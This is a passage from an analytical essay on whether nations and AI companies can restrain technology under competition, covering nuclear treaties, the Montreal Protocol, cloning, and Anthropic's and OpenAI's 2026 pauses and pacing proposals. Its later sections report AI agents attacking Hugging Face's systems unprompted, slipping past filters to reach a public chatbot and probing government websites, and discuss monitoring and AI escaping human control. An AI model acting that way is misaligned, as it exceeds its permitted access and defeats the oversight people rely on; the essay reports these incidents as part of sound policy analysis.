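Hatz reports two explanations for the failure of the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing hostility, fears for national sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme ten months before Baruch presented the plan, so fairer terms might not have persuaded him either.

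### Test bans

Countries found it easier to agree about nuclear testing because they could detect one another's tests. By the early 1960s, radioactive fallout was turning up in milk and children's teeth, and large public campaigns opposed testing. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because instruments could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year to settle doubtful cases, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three. Both superpowers went on to explode far more bombs underground than they had in the air, so the treaty did more to stop fallout than to slow the development of weapons. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the air until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

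A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear tests, but it has never taken effect because nine of the countries that must ratify it have not. Even so, only North Korea has openly tested a bomb since 1998. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) warns that this restraint is at risk. The United States has accused China of a secret test and threatened to resume its own testing "on an equal basis". Inspectors could help resolve the accusation, but nobody can send them until the treaty is in force.

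### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were four at the time. By 1975 there were six, or seven counting India, which had tested a device but had no arsenal. There are now nine. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the warheads they inherited from the Soviet Union.

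Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and describing what might happen if the talks failed, so his forecast may have been too gloomy from the start. But it was not absurd, because states undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, according to Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of technology. Maas notes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states abandoned most of them.

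The usual explanation is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without the bomb promised not to acquire it and to accept inspections. In return, the five countries that had already tested one promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping other countries from getting the bomb.

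The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not fully explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons, because countries chose whether to join. India, Israel and Pakistan wanted to keep the option of a bomb and never signed. Sweden signed after losing interest in its own programme. Iraq and Libya signed and cheated, while North Korea signed and later left. Argentina and Brazil gave up their rival programmes and began inspecting each other's nuclear plants in 1991, several years before either joined the treaty.

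Cost explains even less about which countries built nuclear weapons. Pakistan and North Korea are poor and built them anyway, while West Germany, Japan and Canada could easily have paid for them but didn't build any. Cost did matter in Sweden, where commanders realised that a bomb would use up money they wanted for aircraft and ships.

Alliances probably mattered most for the countries best able to build a bomb. The United States promised to defend West Germany and Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary. When South Korea and Taiwan started nuclear weapons programmes in the 1970s, it threatened to withdraw its support, and both backed down. The Non-Proliferation Treaty strengthened this pressure by giving inspectors the right to inspect nuclear sites and making secret programmes illegal.

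For Japan, an ally's nuclear weapons were a substitute for the protection its own would have provided, although nuclear weapons have no substitute as explosives. This fits the rule that restraint needs substitutes, but it also makes the rule less deterministic, because the substitute exists as a result of American governments' decision to offer it.

### After New START

The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that there were about 12,187 at the beginning of 2026.

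| Country | Warheads available for use | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| Britain | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| World | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the decline happened in the 1990s, when the Soviet Union had collapsed and the rivalry had faded, although officials often credit recent treaties. Some of the cuts did not need a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, though neither could properly check what the other did.

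Arsenals therefore rose and fell with the rivalry, as a determinist would expect, but rivalry did not dictate their size. For decades each superpower had tens of thousands of warheads while China had a few hundred at most, yet neither superpower attacked China. Competition may have made it hard for a great power to go without the bomb, but it did not require 70,000 warheads.

The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed launchers. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that it expired on February 5, 2026, leaving both countries with no legally binding limit on deploying such weapons. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Donald Trump rejected the offer and called for a "new, improved and modernized Treaty", according to Cyprus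 Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discuss reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that would have ended in August.

On November 19 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026), and they set no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). That morning Trump said China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, more than half of its usable stockpile, and called this "a hard thing".

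American officials say that a treaty with Russia alone no longer makes sense. China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier, and the American defence department expects it to have about 1,000 by 2030. Usable warheads worldwide increased in 2025 for the ninth year running, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). They are also becoming harder to count. Kristensen and Korda (2026) point out in *World nuclear forces* that researchers have lost New START's declarations as a source of official figures.

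### Doing without nuclear power

Countries had much more freedom over reactors than over bombs. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) compares four countries. France gets 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government tried to bring reactors back, 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Germany decided to close its plants, and it shut the last in 2023. The United States never banned nuclear power, but its regulator kept tightening the safety rules. American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and companies stopped ordering new ones.

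AI Impacts also estimated what this restraint cost. Under different rules, nuclear electricity in the United States might be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. The country uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so moving a fifth of that from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion. It would also avoid about $30 billion of climate damage and 20,000 early deaths from air pollution each year. Replacing natural gas instead would save hardly any money and about a tenth as many lives.

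These losses are large, but they put a country at little disadvantage against its rivals. The $16 billion is 4 per cent of what Americans spend on electricity and less than a tenth of 1 per cent of national income, whereas Kaufmann and Pape put the cost of abolition to Britain at 1.8 per cent of national income. So Barnett and colleagues are right that nuclear power is an easy case, even though people died from coal smoke.

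Forgoing nuclear reactors looks so easy partly because restraint kept them expensive. Builders usually learn to make a technology more cheaply as they make more of it. By stopping construction, regulators and protesters stopped much of that learning, which made coal and gas look like better substitutes than they otherwise might have.

Rising demand for electricity is now putting pressure on American restrictions on nuclear power. AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* criticises the government for fast-tracking reactors to supply AI data centres at the expense of safety.

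### How chemical companies came to support a ban

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap gases that do not burn or poison people. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators from the 1930s, and later in spray cans, foam and air conditioners. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring.

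The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when it no longer expected strict rules. The likely replacements cost several times as much, so nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal.

In 1986 DuPont and other American producers came out in support of an international limit on CFCs. They expected the United States to restrict CFCs anyway, and a purely American rule would have lost them foreign customers to European companies. An international limit would also create a market for substitutes, which big chemical companies were best placed to invent. The producers had little to lose, since CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales.

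The 1987 Montreal Protocol required members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Six months later, after a scientific panel confirmed that ozone was disappearing, DuPont promised to stop making them altogether. Governments tightened the treaty until rich countries had to stop production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010.

Countries outside the treaty could have taken over the CFC business. To prevent this, members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, then stop selling to them, and refuse refrigerators and other goods that contained CFCs. Suppose a manufacturer makes $11 on each refrigerator it exports if it uses CFCs and $10 if it uses something else. If its country stays out of the treaty, it loses all its buyers in member countries. When those countries make up a share *m* of the export market, the manufacturer earns $11 × (1 − *m*) for every $10 it would earn if its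 country joined. Staying out becomes less profitable than joining once *m* passes one-eleventh, about 9 per cent.

The pressure to join is weak when there are few members, so the treaty took effect only after countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had joined. China and India still held out. They had done little of the damage and were just beginning to buy refrigerators in large numbers. In 1990 the rich countries agreed to pay poorer countries' costs of switching from CFCs, and China and India joined within two years. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

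Substitutes were essential to this success, but most of them arrived after the treaty. In 1987 spray cans could already use other propellants, but the gas in most refrigerators and car air conditioners had no proven replacement. Chemical companies began selling one in the early 1990s because the treaty had guaranteed them customers. Electronics companies, which had cleaned circuit boards with CFCs, found that they could use water or skip the cleaning. Someone applying the substitutes rule in 1986 might well have predicted failure.

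Verification was also unusually easy because CFCs mix throughout the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. After the authorities there cracked down, emissions fell again.

### Human cloning

In 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult's cell. Dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of people, and there is no good evidence that anyone has done it. Barnett and colleagues accept this as an apparent exception to their view, but argue that one generation of restraint is weak evidence when the technology's benefits take so long to arrive.

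Human cloning would take decades to give a country a competitive advantage. If a government had secretly cloned a thousand of its best physicists in 1998, the clones would now be about 27 and just starting their careers. Many might not have become physicists, since a clone shares the donor's genes but not their upbringing. No country could yet have fallen behind by obeying a ban, so we don't know whether a ban would survive competitive pressure.

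But the slow payoff is only one reason why nobody clones people. The method is also dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and when Chinese researchers first cloned monkeys this way, they implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies. Demand is low too, because people who cannot conceive have safer ways to become parents. Cloning has spread where it is legal and has paying customers, such as polo pony breeders in Argentina. The absence of human cloning is therefore weak evidence both of restraint and against determinism.

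Gene editing offers slightly better evidence, because at least one scientist was eager to try it. In 2018 He Jiankui announced in China that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. The Chinese government put him on trial rather than welcoming an early lead, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

### Technologies left unbuilt

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for clearer examples. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts only cases in which someone could have expected a large gain and held back because of harm to others. Besides nuclear power, the group has investigated solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere) and human challenge trials (deliberately infecting volunteers to test a vaccine).

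AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. Challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. But the boards that approve medical research get blamed if a volunteer dies, and rarely for deaths caused by delay.

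It is less clear that any country or company was tempted. A country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everyone else, and Pfizer would not have sold many more vaccines if they had been approved earlier. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt its own examples. Competition pushes people to seek private advantage, and a technology can be worth trillions to the world without giving anyone much reason to race for it.

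Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* has a much longer list of abandoned technologies. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. American engineers worked on nuclear-powered aircraft but gave up because of the cost and risk. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

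Maas admits that these cases have very different explanations. Many projects ended because they cost too much, seemed unlikely to work or duplicated something else, and others ended because of infighting. Only a few ended because of moral concern, treaties or public pressure. Teller's bomb was a poor test of restraint, because smaller bombs could already destroy any target worth attacking. The list also includes the disputed ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan.

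Maas thinks many more cases are missing from the record. That is probably right, but the gaps also make it impossible to know how many of the abandoned ideas were bad.

In the more convincing cases, the private gain from developing the technology while others held back was small or slow to arrive. A few people could stop the project, such as the regulators who license reactors or the scientists who decide which experiments are respectable. Often the public already disliked the technology, and an accident such as Chernobyl strengthened its opponents' case. Maas adds that states found it easier to give up a weapon that needed years of work and had no profitable uses along the way. Maas thinks AI mostly lacks these features. For example, an AI company can sell each model while it trains the next.

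### A ban without inspectors

In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without waiting for other countries. Three years later the Biological Weapons Convention banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling them. The convention had no inspectors, because the Soviet Union would not have accepted them and Western governments thought such weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

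The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Satellites could not confirm that a weapons programme existed, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory look much alike from above. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

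Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections nobody could prove them wrong. Breaking the ban on biological weapons gave the Soviet Union little that it could use. The United States did not restart its own programme when it found out, and it could still threaten nuclear retaliation. But it found out some seventeen years after the treaty opened for signature, a delay that would have been dangerous if biological weapons had been as decisive as atomic bombs.

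### How well the nuclear analogy fits AI

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Critics of the comparison point out that a bomb is a physical object with one purpose, while AI is software with thousands of uses. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled the bomb from the beginning. People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, but Hiroshima left little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons.

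Hatz accepts these differences but still thinks the comparison is useful. It gives writers precise terms for discussing deterrence and stability, and shows them what has failed, such as a plan that seems to lock in one country's lead. It also makes radical ideas respectable, because the United States once formally offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. This favourable verdict partly follows from how Hatz chose the works. The review includes only those that engage closely with a nuclear example and make recommendations for AI, so it leaves out writers who considered the comparison briefly and dismissed it.

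The most practical parallel is between uranium and the advanced chips used to develop AI. Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers in the review, argues that verifying an AI agreement might become no harder than verifying a nuclear one if inspectors focus on chips. Girish Sastry and colleagues find the parallel weaker because chips give off no radiation, which makes them easier to hide, and because nothing in nuclear history resembles the release of a trained model that anyone can copy.

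Soviet spies took the design of the plutonium bomb out of Los Alamos in 1945, but the Soviet Union needed four more years to mine uranium and build reactors before it could test a copy. Someone who stole a finished AI model would need only enough computers to run it.

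## The leading AI companies under competition

The companies that lead AI development have customers and investors to satisfy, unlike the governments that built the atomic bomb. Two of these companies were founded partly out of worry about how others would build AI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, promised at the start to put humanity's benefit ahead of profit. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2021 to develop the technology more carefully. If competitive pressure overrides what people want, we would expect these companies to have weakened or broken some of their promises.

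### Early promises

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The trigger would typically be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough or careful enough, and it has kept competing with all its rivals.

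In 2022 Google and Anthropic were both holding back chatbots. Google thought a release could damage its reputation, and Anthropic, which had trained the first Claude by the summer, did not want to set off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and it drew an estimated 100 million users in about two months. Google's managers declared a "code red" and announced a rival, Bard, in February 2023. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine the same week, then had to limit the length of conversations because the chatbot had threatened some users. Anthropic released Claude in March.

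Two companies' restraint therefore achieved little once a third went ahead. But Anthropic's caution did not ruin the company. According to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Anthropic was winning the race by September 2026, so a later entrant was able to erase whatever first-mover advantage OpenAI gained from ChatGPT.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. No major company paused, and one signer, Elon Musk, announced his own AI company that July.

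Competition may not be the only reason the leading AI companies did not pause in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to seriously deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so nobody could have used the time well. He compares studying the dangers of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

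### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up with them. This restraint was strictly unilateral because it applied regardless of what rivals did.

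The promise ended on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version separates what the company recommends for the whole industry from what it will do itself, which is mainly to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with some outside review. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

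An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed the change on "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026) put it more mildly in its announcement, presenting the new version as the result of two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

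Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that some people now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless, and asks why other companies should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep.

Anthropic's decision to give up its promise is the clearest sign of competitive pressure in the companies' record. No rival had displaced Anthropic, and the promise had never led to a publicly known pause, so the pressure came from Anthropic's expectation that it would lose by keeping the promise. However, we have only the company's word for that, and a company that simply wanted to keep building would have given the same reason.

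The policy did affect other companies. Safety frameworks like it became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. California's law requires large developers to publish such a framework. That is far less than a duty to pause, but it also applies to less scrupulous competitors.

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. A day later, in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, a longtime critic of the race, attacked the usual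 defence of AI company leaders, that they can't stop the race but can race more safely than others. Soares does not claim to know whether that is moral, but argues that anyone who takes on such a responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances.

### What 272 experts expected

Experts were already worried about competition before the promise was dropped. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 of them in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts anonymously rated 24 risks, gave their reasons, and could revise their answers after seeing one another's. For each risk, they estimated the probability of different levels of harm over the next five years. The worst level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something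 like democracy.

One of the 24 risks was competitive dynamics, in which companies or states in an AI race develop and deploy systems so quickly that they become more likely to release unsafe ones. If nobody added new safeguards, the experts expected it to be about as severe as any other risk. It scored 3.49 out of 5, level with AI systems that have dangerous capabilities. They gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 (uncertainty range 12.0 to 21.6 per cent), compared with 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities.

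The experts also considered a scenario with practical safeguards in place. They still gave five risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but put competitive dynamics between 5 and 10 per cent. They evidently thought institutions could restrain competition to some extent. But this scenario assumes the safeguards are in place, and competition is one of the main reasons companies might not adopt them.

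These numbers are averages of opinion, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk above or below the 10 per cent cutoff. The financial threshold is also fairly low for such a large industry. For example, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in one day in February 2023, after Bard made a mistake in a promotional video. Because the category combines companies with states, it doesn't show which rivalry the experts feared more.

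They held AI developers and governments most responsible for dealing with the risks, but judged users and the general public most vulnerable to them. A company that cuts corners would therefore bear only part of the harm, which strengthens the temptation to race.

### OpenAI stops twice

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI also had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's response.

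Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Then, for two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, on the latest models it meant to release. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, though smaller training runs and tests continued.

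OpenAI used the two-week pause in training to isolate its research systems and expand monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff can't rule out a real danger within another 30 minutes, they have to pause the run. Monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored work uses, and a less careful rival could avoid this extra computing.

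Anthropic made the opposite decision that month. It said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so they faced similar commercial pressure. OpenAI's recent accident probably explains more of the difference between their decisions than a greater willingness to give up business does.

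The second pause followed another failure on September 20, when an OpenAI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company had meanwhile disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer.

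OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The wider pause may have lasted only about six days, since Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates that decision to September 25. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again.

In mid-November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the model family whose hacking ability had worried the company in August. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so OpenAI was still near the front after both pauses.

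### Models held back in November

By then Anthropic was the company slowing down. It had paused the general release of new frontier models (models at the leading edge of capability) and delayed full internal use of one of them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It had also pushed back the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. The delay let the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems.

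Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). According to the report, many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

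A purely commercial race should discourage companies from holding back a release, because they lose sales. But holding back a model does not necessarily slow the race, because the company's researchers can still use it to build the next one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A company that used such a model for research without selling it might gain more on its rivals than one that sold it but did not use it for research.

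Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for slowing down. Its shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on November 30, the day Amodei announced the delay, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, because the price also moved for other reasons.

### What a few weeks can test

None of these pauses contradicts the founders of Mechanize, who accept that people may delay a technology and claim only that nobody can forgo it. The pauses are evidence about whether companies can choose their speed, but only over short periods. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

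If the leading company is three months (about 13 weeks) ahead, a two-week pause would use up about 15 per cent of its lead, and a six-week pause about 46 per cent. A longer pause would show whether the company would give up its lead rather than continue development. The actual lead may be shorter than three months. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to be less than a month ahead when it most needs time for safety work.

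Some people defend racing as a way to gain time for safety work. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes what he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the idea that people who think their company is building something catastrophic should stop work and tell the world why. Alexander supports a global pause, but if nobody agrees to one, he wants more careful companies to be able to build dangerous AI first, hold it back while they make it safer, and release it at the last possible moment. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this is in practice the same as plain racing, since both plans call for one's own side to accelerate. If the careful companies' lead is under a month, Buterin's objection is hard to answer, because the race would have brought the danger closer in exchange for a few weeks of safety work.

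Amodei rejects this description of Anthropic's strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the company wants a "Race to the Top", in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and competition makes others copy them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

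Competition for staff can push companies towards caution, and CA23, who is otherwise critical, thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices. But this pressure favours practices that recruits can see and that require little sacrifice. Amodei also admits that it works best for the leading company, and that this company speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

A better test would be for a leading company to pause, then resume if no rivals follow. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop its capabilities research and move those staff to safety and products instead of laying them off. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone. If rivals were racing partly out of fear of the leader, some might slow down too. If none did, the company would have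 lost weeks or months before resuming. Irving admits that deciding whether to resume is harder than it sounds, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were really pausing.

In a statement quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), Anthropic argued that if one laboratory paused, another would take the lead, and the wider deliberation that is missing would still not happen. This prediction is reasonable but untested, because nobody has tried a long pause and openly invited others to join.

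### Asking for a rule that binds everyone

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signers, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development if necessary, but did not ask their own employers to stop.

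Employees had some power to make themselves heard because the companies compete hard for researchers. That power may not last if AI takes over more of the research.

In his September essay, Amodei used the same phrase and proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the call. White found in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers around the world were more divided than the developers.

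If the leading AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, they would all benefit from a law that made every one of them wait, but none will wait alone and lose customers to the others. This could explain why fierce competitors would ask for a law that slows them down. An informal deal would be hard to keep, because any company that broke it would win customers from the rest.

Such a deal may also be illegal. American antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, and Amodei notes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. The chief executives' endorsements are still weak evidence of what they would accept, because they risk nothing by praising a proposal before anyone drafts the law.

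### Fourteen days or ninety

Amodei's November essay proposed legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of progress. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because AI has benefits and authoritarian states might build it first.

The limit on self-improvement would be a waiting period. After training a model much more capable than earlier ones, a company could not use it to help build better models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will adopt a 14-day version on its own, as an experiment.

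These numbers are a rare measure of competitive pressure. If Amodei is sincere, Anthropic would accept a wait of 60 to 90 days if the law also bound its rivals, but only 14 days otherwise, so competition shortens the wait by 46 to 76 days per model. The difference would be smaller if Amodei named a high figure because he did not expect Congress to act soon, or if Anthropic later lengthens its own wait, as he says it may.

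Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if AI is six generations away from escaping human control, waiting 14 days each time would delay the escape by 84 days. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

Häggström recognises that even 84 days is an overestimate, because it assumes no progress during the wait. Researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model makes research *k* times as fast, *w* days of work with the old one achieve as much as *w*/*k* days with the new one, so a wait of *w* days sets research back by only *w*(1 − 1/*k*) days.

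| Waiting period | New model makes research 25% faster | Twice as fast | Five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.8 days lost | 7 days lost | 11.2 days lost |
| 60 days | 12 days lost | 30 days lost | 48 days lost |
| 90 days | 18 days lost | 45 days lost | 72 days lost |

The limit slows progress only a little when AI helps slightly and a lot when it helps greatly, as a limit on runaway self-improvement should. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk, but the limit would add less time than he hopes for. If each of six generations doubled the speed of research, 90-day waits would add about nine months, and Anthropic's 14-day waits would add six weeks.

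### Whom a rule would protect

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself. Karpf, from the opposite side of politics, had earlier made a related objection. He agrees that commercial racing is dangerous and that regulation can redirect it, but thinks the company that is winning should not decide how.

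A pacing law could protect the leading companies in two ways. First, compliance could take a larger share of smaller companies' revenue. If evaluators, audits and risk reports cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion and 10 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $500 million. Second, the design of the limit could preserve the leader's advantage. Suppose the leader's models score 100 on some scale and a challenger's score 90. Letting every company improve by 10 points a year would keep the leader ahead for good, while capping every company at 110 that year would give the challenger time to catch up.

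Amodei's waiting period is closer to a ceiling, since it applies only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, and a company that is behind could keep using its own weaker models. Anthropic is among the companies the waiting period would slow most, which counts against the simplest version of the charge. An exemption for small developers could remove much of the burden.

A rule can be good even when companies support it out of self-interest. DuPont expected to profit from an international limit on CFCs, and the limit still protected the ozone layer. But governments wrote that treaty, and scientists could measure the gases. AI companies know far more about the danger of their technology than legislators do, so legislators have to rely on them for much of the evidence. Outside evaluators could narrow that gap if the companies do not choose which evaluators get access.

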